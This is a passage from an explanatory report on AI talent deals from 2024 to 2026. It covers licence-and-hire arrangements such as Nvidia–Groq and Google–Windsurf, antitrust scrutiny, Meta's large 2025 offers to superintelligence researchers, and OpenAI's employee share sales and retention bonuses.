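People who join a start-up often accept less cash in return for options, on the understanding that they will do well if the founders do. An ordinary sale largely ensures this, because the founders can't sell the company without selling everyone's shares. In a licensing deal, the founders can be paid separately, and the staff then depend on whatever the founders and the buyer choose to give them. The Carta commentator said Windsurf had damaged "the unwritten but very important rules" of start-up work. A sensible recruit would now ask what happens to their options if the founders leave under a licence.

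The buyers' needs probably explain more of the difference between Groq and Windsurf than the founders' loyalty does. Nvidia wanted nine in ten of Groq's staff, so it had good reason to keep them happy. Google wanted roughly one in six of Windsurf's, and the rest got better terms once another buyer wanted them. Inflection fits this explanation less well, since Microsoft took nearly everyone and their options still came to almost nothing. But the price in that deal was far below Inflection's last valuation.

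The founders may also have left for reasons other than money. Shazeer had left Google because it would not release his work, and he came back to help lead its most important model. Someone who wants to build frontier models may feel more loyal to that work than to any employer, and a start-up that can't afford enough compute is a poor place to do it.

### Could these start-ups have carried on?

Defenders of these deals say that they return money to investors and employees when a start-up can no longer compete. Poolside is the best example. According to 권서아 (2026), in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*, its founders told shareholders that in late 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a large cluster of chips, failed, and lost the cluster. Character.AI's later bankruptcy, which it blamed partly on high development costs, also supports their argument, because its investors did much better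 in 2024 than they would have by waiting.

The defence is weaker for Groq and Windsurf. Groq had raised $750 million only months before its deal. Windsurf had $82 million in annual revenue and more than 350 business customers, according to McKay's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. The company found a buyer within days, even without its founders.

An outright purchase would also have returned money to investors, and probably to more of the staff, so the defence of these deals depends on speed. A merger review can take many months, and a start-up that is short of cash, or whose researchers are already getting other offers, may not last that long. This is a serious argument, but it implies that the buyer is paying partly to avoid the review.

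### How competition regulators have responded

US law requires companies to notify the government before large mergers so that regulators can examine them. According to one source, technology giants took start-ups' leaders without buying the companies outright in at least six recent deals, including Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale AI, and none of these deals went through the full notification process. The Federal Trade Commission announced in January 2026 that it was reviewing arrangements that combine licensing with hiring. The following month, three senators described these arrangements in a letter as de facto mergers.

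The Justice Department has gone further with Groq, opening an investigation shortly after the deal was announced to find out whether Nvidia had structured it to avoid antitrust scrutiny. It has also sent the company a formal request for information. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, wrote on the day of the announcement that a non-exclusive licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive" even as Groq's leaders moved to Nvidia, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025).

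Neither agency had announced a conclusion by early November 2026. The Justice Department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, according to a New York Times report cited by Reuters. A fine would not return Ross and his engineers to Groq, and the investigation does not seem to have deterred Nvidia. In October, Nvidia was in early talks with another start-up, Reflection AI, and one option was to hire its staff and license its technology, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Constantin (2026), *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*.

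## Meta's 2025 offers to superintelligence researchers

A licensing deal requires founders who are willing to leave their company. In the summer of 2025, Meta also made individual offers to people at companies whose founders had refused to sell. It was recruiting them for a new group to build superintelligence, a loose term for AI that outperforms people at every task. Most of the record figures that still circulate about AI pay come from this campaign, and Meta has disputed many of them.

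### Scale AI and the new lab

Meta was behind its rivals when it began recruiting. Its Llama models had done well in 2023 and 2024, but Llama 4 flopped in April 2025 amid complaints of a rushed release and possibly inflated test scores, according to *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025). Some well-known engineers had already left, including Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. By early June, Meta had reportedly offered dozens of researchers packages of seven to nine figures, but one venture capitalist had heard of three cases in which it still lost the candidate to OpenAI or Anthropic.

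That month Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, which supplies the labelled data that other companies use to train their models. The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, became Meta's chief AI officer, and several of his staff moved with him. Goldman likened the arrangement to the Inflection and Character.AI deals. The $14.3 billion was for the stake, so it should not count as Wang's pay.

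Wang was to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub. Wang had made his fortune from the work of many contractors who label data, and had not come up through research. Some of the people he tried to hire held this background against him.

### Recruiting by house call

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did much of the recruiting himself. He kept a "literal list" of the researchers he wanted (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). He visited some of them at home, occasionally with homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Others first got a WhatsApp message from him or a senior colleague, then had a quick round of interviews (Outlook Business, *Mira Murati’s AI Start-Up TML's Researchers Reject Meta’s $1 Billion Job Offer*).

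Zuckerberg twice tried to buy a start-up before recruiting from it. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, turned him down, and Zuckerberg then hired that company's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also refused to sell her new company, Thinking Machines Lab. Zuckerberg responded by approaching more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, a Wall Street Journal article by Jin and Hagey (2025), calls this "a full-scale raid".

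The campaign quickly brought in at least 16 scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The OpenAI hires included Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had opened the company's Zurich office only months earlier, and Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. An OpenAI engineer called the loss of Zhao and three colleagues "huge" in a post he later deleted, according to The Decoder (2025). On 25 July Zuckerberg chose Zhao to set the new lab's research agenda.

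As part of his offer to Gross and Friedman, Zuckerberg also agreed to acquire NFDG, the venture capital firm they had founded together.

### What the $100 million referred to

Sam Altman made the first big number public in mid-June, when he said on the podcast Uncapped that Meta was making "giant offers" to many of his staff, "like $100 million signing bonuses", and more than that in yearly pay. Taken literally, this meant over $200 million within a year for someone who accepted.

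Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman's account "dishonest" at a staff meeting, according to remarks obtained by The Verge. He said that only a small number of people in leadership roles received very large offers, and that these were more complicated than a cash bonus. WIRED later reported that he had acknowledged that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation.

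Several outlets suggested that Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had received a $100 million signing bonus, which Beyer called "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*. He did not publish what Meta was paying him, so his denial does not rule out a very large package.

Altman had reason to exaggerate Meta's offers. An OpenAI researcher who has heard of $100 million bonuses may be unimpressed by a real offer of $20 million, and The Decoder raised the possibility that Altman was trying to disrupt the recruiting by driving up Meta's costs. Bosworth had reason to understate the offers, because he was speaking to employees who earned far less than the newcomers. Both men said Meta had made a few offers of around $100 million, but only Altman said that anyone had been promised that much as a signing bonus.

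Meta's offers could include compensation for equity that recruits would forfeit by leaving their old company, which may explain part of the confusion. If a researcher would lose, say, $30 million of unvested OpenAI equity by leaving, and Meta replaces it in cash on the first day, the payment looks like a signing bonus but leaves the researcher no richer than before.

### WIRED's $300 million

At the start of July, WIRED cited several sources with direct knowledge of Meta's offers, who said they ran up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Some of the stock would vest immediately, and at least ten of the offers had gone to OpenAI staff. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) likewise put the largest first-year packages above $100 million. A $300 million contract on these terms would pay an average of less than $67 million in each of the three later years,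 so it would give a researcher a stronger incentive to join than to stay.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the figures were false and that people had "misrepresented" the company's packages "all over the place". heise online's *Meta courts OpenAI employees* also reported a denial. Zuckerberg was vaguer, telling The Information that month that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate" but that there was "an absolute premium" for the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. None of these statements included correct figures.

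*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* adds that none of the ten people who moved from OpenAI had been offered $300 million. If that is right, either very few offers reached WIRED's ceiling or the people who received the largest offers stayed where they were.

### Three individual packages

Reports about named researchers are more useful because they can be compared with what those researchers did next. Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's AI models, accepted an offer from Meta. Bloomberg first reported the offer as "tens of millions of dollars per year", in an article republished by Fortune (2025). It later put the package at more than $200 million over several years. The two figures agree if the contract ran for about four years.

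Matt Deitke was 24 and had left a doctoral programme to work at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, where he led work on a chatbot called Molmo. He then co-founded a start-up, Vercept. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* cites a New York Times report that he rejected about $125 million from Meta because he wanted to stay with Vercept. Zuckerberg met him, and Meta came back with up to $250 million in stock and cash over four years, of which up to $100 million could come in the first year. Deitke joined in July. He called the project "the most exciting bet I've seen in tech history", according to Benzinga's *'Zuck Reached Out And We Chatted'*. The meeting and the doubled offer came within the same few days, so outsiders can't tell which persuaded him.

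The largest offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had worked at Meta for 11 years before 2023. Jin and Hagey describe a package of about $1 billion that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years with top bonuses and "extraordinary stock performance". Tulloch turned the offer down. Stone called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising.

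WIRED reported that Meta offered other staff at Thinking Machines $200 million to more than $1 billion, and that nobody accepted. Meta replied that it had made offers "only to a handful of people" there, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025).

| Who | Reported amount and term | Form | Reported by | Outcome | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
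| Several OpenAI staff | $100 million, plus more each year | Signing bonus, according to Altman | Altman, via Lutz | Bosworth disputed it | Unnamed |
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million over four years | Includes stock that vests at once | WIRED, via The Decoder | Meta denied the figures | Unnamed |
| Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai | $100 million | Signing bonus | Several outlets, via Axios | Joined; Beyer denied the bonus | Meta, 2025 |
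| Pang | Over $200 million over several years | Breakdown not reported | Bloomberg, via Lutz | Accepted | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| Deitke | About $125 million, then up to $250 million over four years | Stock and cash | New York Times, via IBTimes UK | Refused the first, accepted the second | Meta, July 2025 |
| Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Stock and bonuses | Jin and Hagey | Refused; joined later on undisclosed pay | Leaving Meta, September 2026; next job unknown |
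| Other Thinking Machines staff | $200 million to over $1 billion over several years | Not reported | WIRED, via TechRepublic | All refused at the time; Meta disputed the report | Unnamed |

### The conditions

Bloomberg reported that the new hires received a salary, a signing bonus and Meta stock. Meta typically tied the stock to performance and could spread it over more than the usual four years. Anyone who left early could forfeit the rest, and Meta could vary the payout with its share price.

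These terms seem to contradict WIRED's report of stock that vested at once. Both accounts may be right, because Meta negotiated separately with each person, and a contract could release some stock on the first day and the rest over many years. The difference matters for loyalty because only the unvested part gives a researcher a reason to stay.

The dependence on the share price also helps explain how a newspaper and a company can disagree sharply about the same contract. Suppose a researcher is offered $600 million in stock, valued at the signing-day price, and up to $150 million in bonuses. If the share price doubles and the researcher earns every bonus, the total is $1.35 billion. If the price stays flat and the researcher earns half the bonuses, it is $675 million. A journalist could accurately report that the package might be worth $1.35 billion, and Meta's spokesman could fairly object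 that nobody had promised that amount.

### Compute as an inducement

Zuckerberg offered researchers computing power as well as money. He told The Information that "having basically the most compute per researcher" was a strategic advantage and helped to attract the best people. He also announced plans for a data centre campus large enough to cover much of Manhattan.

The ratio matters to researchers because they compete with colleagues for chips. If a lab can run 100 large experiments a year and has 50 senior researchers, each gets two. With 500 researchers, most would get none. A small, highly paid team gives each member more chances to test their own ideas, which researchers may want regardless of pay. It also gives the company a reason to spend its pay budget on a few people.

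A famous recruit may also attract others. Amy Anton, who recruits AI staff for the investment firm Lightspeed, told the Washington Post, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that big names bring a company credibility. She added that a "trophy case of researchers" is not enough and even a very talented team needs to work well together.

### Why people said no

By August 2025 Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten, according to Jin and Hagey. Many of the others may have received only a message rather than an offer, but some plainly turned down very large sums.

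According to people familiar with the matter, the OpenAI researchers who stayed said they thought OpenAI was closest to AGI, preferred a smaller company, and were wary of putting their work into a product funded mainly by advertising. Others questioned whether they would have as much influence at Meta. One told WIRED that it would take a package of roughly $300 million to get them to move, according to The Decoder.

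Some staff at Thinking Machines doubted that Wang had enough research experience to lead Meta's lab, according to Outlook Business' summary of WIRED's reporting. Many staff had also followed Murati from OpenAI only months earlier. Jin and Hagey emphasize this kind of loyalty to a leader, and write that Murati was known at OpenAI for her emotional intelligence and lack of ego.

Meta did even worse with Anthropic's staff. By August it had hired at least two of them, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Both had worked at Meta for years before, so Meta may have been winning back former colleagues more than persuading Anthropic's staff to leave. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still there. Many of them had known its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for over a decade through effective altruism, a movement that took the dangers of AI seriously early on.

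Reputation also mattered. A sceptic told Goldman (2025) in June that high pay "will not stick if the company feels unstable" or if peers think less of people who work there.

Researchers who refused Meta's offers gave up less money than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's staff held equity that was rising quickly, and investors had valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion within months of its founding. A 3 per cent stake in that company would have been worth $360 million on paper. Those who stayed were betting that their equity would grow, and they could still get a better offer later. The reasons they gave may well be sincere, but they stood to become rich whether they stayed or left.

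Pay has mattered in Tulloch's career decisions but has not always determined them. In 2016 OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman tried to recruit him from Facebook, where he earned $800,000 a year. OpenAI was offering new recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about "such a large paycut". Tulloch stayed at Facebook and joined OpenAI seven years later, when it was famous and its valuation had soared. In 2025 he turned down an offer from Meta worth perhaps a billion dollars.

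Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta after all in October 2025. A spokesperson for the start-up said he had gone "for personal reasons", according to Reuters. Some accounts, including daily.dev's *Meta hires five Thinking Machines Lab founders*, treat the $1.5 billion as his eventual pay. The Wall Street Journal has reported only that he joined on undisclosed terms, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*. By the spring of 2026, Meta had hired seven of the start-up's founding members, less than a year after their unanimous refusal the previous summer.

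### How long the hires stayed

Pang spent about seven months at Meta. He ran the infrastructure its new lab used to train models, then left for OpenAI in February 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. The American Bazaar, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had pursued him aggressively for months.

If $200 million had accrued evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million in seven months. He would have earned less under a longer schedule or a one-year cliff, and more if he had received a block of stock upfront. He probably gave up most of the headline sum, unless OpenAI made up the difference. Meta had paid recruits for the equity they forfeited elsewhere, and a rival could do the same for researchers who left Meta.

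Tulloch told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving, eleven months after he arrived. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person briefed on the matter, that he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new AI assistant. His reasons are unknown. Waiting for the launch suggests some loyalty to the project or the team, though he may also have been waiting for a bonus or a vesting date.

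Two departures are weak evidence about the whole group, most of whom attracted no further coverage. Wang was still running Meta's AI work in autumn 2026. Meta also kept hiring. Three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, were joining in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, followed in August after a short return to OpenAI, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

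In late June 2026, Meta recruited specialists from Virtue AI, a safety start-up, including the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Meta let the team go about three months later. Stone said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He blamed a clash of working styles and said that the lab was still working on safety (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*).

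### The people already at Meta

The median research scientist at Meta earned around $400,000 a year, by Lutz's figures. Even if stock and bonuses tripled that, a new recruit's first-year package of $100 million would be more than 80 times as large. Anton warned in July 2025 that competing publicly for stars can leave existing staff feeling undervalued, and that Meta might have trouble keeping them.

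Several senior people left Meta. Yann LeCun, who founded its older research lab, FAIR, in 2013, left after 12 years. The company also cut 600 jobs from its AI research. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the widely used programming framework PyTorch, became chief technology officer of Thinking Machines, and Piotr Dollár, a leading computer vision researcher, joined him there, according to daily.dev.

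There is only thin evidence that resentment over pay explains all these departures. LeCun had long argued that language models would not reach human-level intelligence, and Meta had just staked its future on them under a much younger executive, which would be reason enough to leave. Several prominent researchers had also left before the large offers began. The reorganisation clearly moved power and money from the old lab to the new one, so anyone who lost out had several grievances at once.

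### What the lab built

The new lab named its models Muse, starting with the Muse Spark family. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a computer with a single graphics card, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta (META) Unveils Muse Glimmer as Open-Source AI Spending Debate Intensifies*. Two much larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, designed to carry out personal and professional tasks. Zuckerberg wrote that they brought the company "to the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

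Independent scores largely supported him. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Wonder Full 56 points on its general index, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53. These scores date from mid-October, and rankings in this field change within weeks. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) also found the models competitive on paper but argued that their pricing and weak support for business customers held them back.

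About sixteen months after the hiring began, Meta had gone from embarrassing itself with Llama 4 to being level with some of the best labs. It had given Llama away for others to build on, but it kept both Wonder models proprietary.

### How much of this the hires explain

The hires were in positions where they could make a difference. Zhao set the research agenda, Pang ran the infrastructure for more than half a year, and Tulloch worked in the core group until just before the October release. Meta had also spent billions of dollars on generative AI before Llama 4, so spending on chips had not been enough by itself. Something other than compute probably changed between the two models, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of people with experience from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

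But other things changed too. Meta's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $51.6 billion, against $30.7 billion a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). Paying fifty stars $50 million a year each, a deliberately high guess, would come to $625 million a quarter, or about 3 per cent of the increase. Much of the rest may have had nothing to do with Muse, but a lab with a far larger computing budget could have improved under its old staff as well. Meta also replaced the lab's leadership and organisation, and it has not published an account of who contributed what. The comparison with Llama 4 can therefore support the claim that the whole overhaul worked, but not that any one researcher was worth $200 million.

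Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the Washington Post that someone who raised Meta's profits by 10 per cent would be "underpaid" at $100 million. Meta's profit was $62.4 billion in 2024, so a package of that size would pay for itself if it raised one year's profit by about 0.16 per cent. Goldfarb added that nobody yet knew how transformative AI would be, and so whether these people were overpaid or underpaid. By the autumn of 2026, Meta's revenue was up 26 per cent on the year, but its operating income had fallen by 37 per cent because costs had grown much faster.

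## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: share sales and retention pay

The OpenAI staff whom Meta tried to recruit in 2025 already held substantial equity in OpenAI, but they could seldom sell it outside a tender offer. Current and former employees sold about $16 billion of equity in four sales between late 2024 and August 2026. OpenAI also paid bonuses and loosened its vesting rules, though for most researchers the rising value of their shares mattered more.

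### Four sales in two years

Nearly all the details come from unnamed people close to the deals. Goldman described the first sale, to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, a week before it closed. According to Clark (2025), *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, SoftBank later made a second, smaller purchase, which most tallies leave out. Bloomberg was first to report that the October 2025 sale had closed, in Ghaffary (2025), *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*. It was also first to report the August 2026 sale, which CTech summarises in *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

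| Date | Price or valuation | Buyer | Total sold | Who could sell | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $210 a share; $157 billion | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion; later reports say $1.5 billion | About 400 current and former staff with stock units issued over two years earlier | $10 million; former staff assured of at least $2 million |
| Mid-2025 | $300 billion | SoftBank | $1 billion | Employees; rules not reported | Not reported |
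| October 2025 | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX and T. Rowe Price | $6.6 billion | Current and former staff who had held shares for over two years; more than 600 sold | $30 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI | About $7 billion | Current and former staff | Not reported |

This section uses $500 billion for OpenAI's October 2025 valuation because the first news reports of the share sale all give that figure. They include Bloomberg's, the Reuters story in RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* and the CNBC story in Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). Bloomberg had also reported that price in August, during the talks. Later articles disagree about the valuation. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) put it at around $400 billion,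 a figure that Smalera (2026), in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, traces to coverage of a Wall Street Journal article published seven months after the sale.

Some sources also get the date wrong. Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) puts the sale in October 2024, probably because OpenAI raised the same amount, $6.6 billion, from investors that month. That was new money for the company, and none of it went to staff.

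### Who got what in October 2025

About 75 of the 600 sellers sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Together they received about $2.25 billion of the $6.6 billion total, leaving about $4.35 billion for the other 525, or about $8.3 million each on average. The average across all 600 was $11 million.

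Both averages are slightly too high, since there were more than 600 sellers. The typical seller may have received much less than $8.3 million, because a few people selling just under the limit would pull the average up. Still, these are pre-tax cash sums, so they are more reliable than most figures in this field. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a court that he owned shares worth roughly $30 billion, but that is paper wealth, about a thousand times the most anyone could sell in October.

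Most OpenAI employees sold no shares. The company had roughly 3,000 full-time employees that summer, and some of the 600 sellers had already left. The two-year rule excluded everyone who had joined recently, which was a large share of the staff because the company was growing so fast.

Those who qualified could have sold more than they did. OpenAI had first planned a sale of $6 billion and then raised the ceiling to $10.3 billion, but only about two-thirds of that changed hands. A person briefed on internal discussions told CNBC that the company took this as a vote of confidence in its future. It would be odd if the company had taken it any other way, but recent history did favour holding on. Someone who sold $10 million of stock to SoftBank in late 2024 gave up a holding that would have been worth about $32 million in October 2025, if it had risen in line with OpenAI's valuation. (The true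 figure is somewhat lower, because OpenAI issued new shares to investors in between.)

The Decoder reports that OpenAI raised the limit on how much stock each person could sell from $10 million to $30 million because investors asked for it. The higher limit may have helped to keep senior researchers, but it seems to have begun as a way to meet investors' demand for more stock.

The sale hardly reduced the staff's total stake in OpenAI either. According to Nusca, the company expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay in 2025, so it was granting new equity about as fast as current and former employees were selling theirs.

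### "Missionaries will beat mercenaries"

By the end of June 2025, Meta had hired several well-known OpenAI researchers. Altman responded in a Slack message to staff, which WIRED obtained and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes at length. He called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" and claimed that Meta had failed to get the people it most wanted. He wrote that the industry would always have some mercenaries, but that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He also claimed that OpenAI cared about building AGI well for its own sake, while other companies wanted it as a means to something else.

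Altman also appealed to money in the message, telling staff that OpenAI's stock had "much more upside" than Meta's (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive*). He added that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organisation. Gizmodo took this as an admission that the mission was no longer enough to keep people.

That may be too harsh, since even missionaries would notice a former colleague earning ten times as much. But it blurs Altman's distinction. A researcher who turned Meta down because OpenAI's shares looked likely to rise faster was also choosing the better-paid option, over a longer period. Altman was right about OpenAI's shares, at least at first. The company's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion within about three months of his message.

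Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in another leaked memo that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", according to The Decoder. He said that he and Altman were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers and that the company was "recalibrating comp", but that he would not keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others". Altman likewise promised that the changes would not be only for "people who Meta happened to target".

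Raising pay only for people with an offer from Meta would have been unfair to everyone else at OpenAI and given them a reason to seek one too. Raising everyone's pay avoids that problem but costs far more, because most of the money goes to people who were not about to leave.

### The bonuses of August 2025

The review led to bonuses for about 1,000 employees, a third of OpenAI's full-time workforce, which the company announced on the eve of GPT-5's launch in August 2025. NDTV, citing The Verge, reports that the most senior researchers would get mid-single-digit millions and engineers hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years. *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Altman called the bonus a "special one-time award" and attributed it to "movement in the market". The award went to researchers and software engineers in applied engineering,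 scaling and safety.

This works as retention pay because it is paid quarterly. A researcher with a $5 million award would receive $625,000 every three months for two years. If the payments stop when someone resigns, as they usually do with such awards, a researcher who left after one year would give up $2.5 million.

That was small next to Meta's largest offers, and it can't have decided whether anyone with such an offer stayed. It was better suited to keeping the much larger group of people who might have left for an extra million or two.

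### A shorter wait to own shares, the same wait to sell them

OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six before Meta's campaign. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff in December 2025 that OpenAI was removing the cliff entirely, according to Bloomberg.

Removing the vesting cliff weakens retention. A recruit with a $6 million grant that vests monthly over four years can now leave after five months with $625,000 of stock. Under the old cliff, that recruit would have left with none. By Walker's reasoning, OpenAI accepted the risk of early departures in order to recruit.

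But that $625,000 is on paper. OpenAI has dropped the twelve-month wait before recruits own their stock, but if it applies the same rule as in its earlier sales, the recruit cannot sell in a tender offer until two years after receiving the stock.

### How the selling rules keep people

Reports differ on whether the two-year rule counts time at the company or time holding shares, and the rule's strength depends on which it is. Clark, writing while the October 2025 deal was still being negotiated, reported that sellers needed to have spent at least two years at the company. Newsio, describing the finished deal, reported that they needed to have held their shares for more than two years, and Goldman described a similar rule for 2024.

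Suppose a researcher joined in January 2024 with an $8 million grant. By October 2025, after 21 months, $3.5 million of it has vested, but she cannot sell any. If the rule is that she must hold the stock for two years from the date she received it, she can resign, keep the $3.5 million and sell it in a later offer. She loses only the $4.5 million that has not vested. If the rule instead requires two years of service, resigning now would also shut her out of later offers, so she has a strong reason to stay three more months. The holding rule is more likely, since the later report gives it. It is also milder, because it delays the cash without requiring anyone to stay.

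OpenAI lets current employees sell their shares before former employees, which gives people a further reason to stay. In the 2024 sale, SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in eligible stock. If everyone had tried to sell everything, former employees would have borne the whole $400 million shortfall. A current employee with $10 million of eligible stock was sure of selling it all, while a former employee with the same holding was sure of selling only $2 million and might have had to keep the rest until the next offer, at an unknown price.

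Even so, this was much milder than OpenAI's earlier threat to bar some former staff from sales. Its previous rules had also penalised people who went to competitors. In June 2024 the company told employees that current and former staff could now take part equally, though the order of priority in December did not treat them quite equally. Goldman noted that the new terms seemed to cover even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Anthropic would not comment on whether any of its employees were selling.

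Because of the limit per person, someone with $60 million of vested stock could sell only half of it in October 2025. She was free to resign, but the value of the unsold half still depended on OpenAI, so she had a financial reason to want the company to succeed even if she worked elsewhere.

Smalera argues that tender offers have become a form of pay. Start-up staff once accepted low salaries and waited for the company to go public. Now the company lets them sell shares every year or so, and decides when and how much they can sell. He sees the concentration of the October money among 75 people as evidence that OpenAI designed the sale for those most likely to have offers elsewhere.

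The argument about timing is persuasive, because an employee who expects another sale next year has a reason to wait for it that a distant listing would not provide. The argument about concentration is weaker. The people with the most to sell were mostly those who had joined early, and any limit reduces what they can get. A sale open to former employees is also a poor way to reward people for staying. Smalera also writes for Augment, a company that trades private shares and has an interest in such sales being seen as important.

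### What cash changes

A tender offer lets staff sell shares they already own for cash, which makes them less dependent on the shares they keep. If an October seller who received $8.3 million lost half of it to tax, the remaining $4.15 million would be more than eleven times the median base salary of an OpenAI research scientist. That person could start a company, take a job at a charity or stop working for several years.

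A researcher who has just sold shares might still have $5 million of unvested stock to lose by resigning. The loss is the same on paper as before the sale, but it matters less to someone with $4 million in the bank than to someone whose savings are all in OpenAI units, who could be giving up the chance of a house. Unvested stock should therefore do the most to keep researchers at OpenAI in the months before a sale, and the least just after one. If money is the main thing keeping people there, resignations should cluster in the weeks after each offer closes.

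OpenAI can counter this with new grants, and its average stock pay of about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 suggests that it does. An employee who sells old shares while receiving new ones still has stock to lose by leaving.

### OpenAI buys the shares itself

OpenAI was the only buyer in the August 2026 sale. It bought $7 billion of stock from current and former staff, and had been preparing to do so since March, when it raised a record $122 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The purchase was equal to about 6 per cent of the money raised. In effect, a company with heavy losses used its investors' money to buy its employees' shares.

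In October 2025, five outside investors agreed to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI used the valuation from its March funding round, without needing a new investor to agree to it. The cash was just as good for staff, but the price was weaker evidence of what their remaining shares were worth that summer.

金融界 also quotes the chief executive of Caplight, a private-market data firm, as saying that many OpenAI employees had by then held fully vested stock for some time, which puts pressure on a company to let them sell. The longer a company stays private, the more its equity pay can leave staff with tax bills and no cash to pay them. Some employees sell in separate private deals instead.

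No report gives the number of sellers in August or the limit on how much each could sell, so unlike for October 2025, the average sale per seller can't be calculated.

### A listing that keeps receding

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Altman told employees that month to expect it "within the next year" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, there was a report that he might wait until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026).

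Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told a staff meeting in August that OpenAI would go public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast. She said that a listing was "not a finish line" and that the March funding let the company choose when to list. Staff had some reason to worry, because Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue and OpenAI's losses had widened sharply, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.

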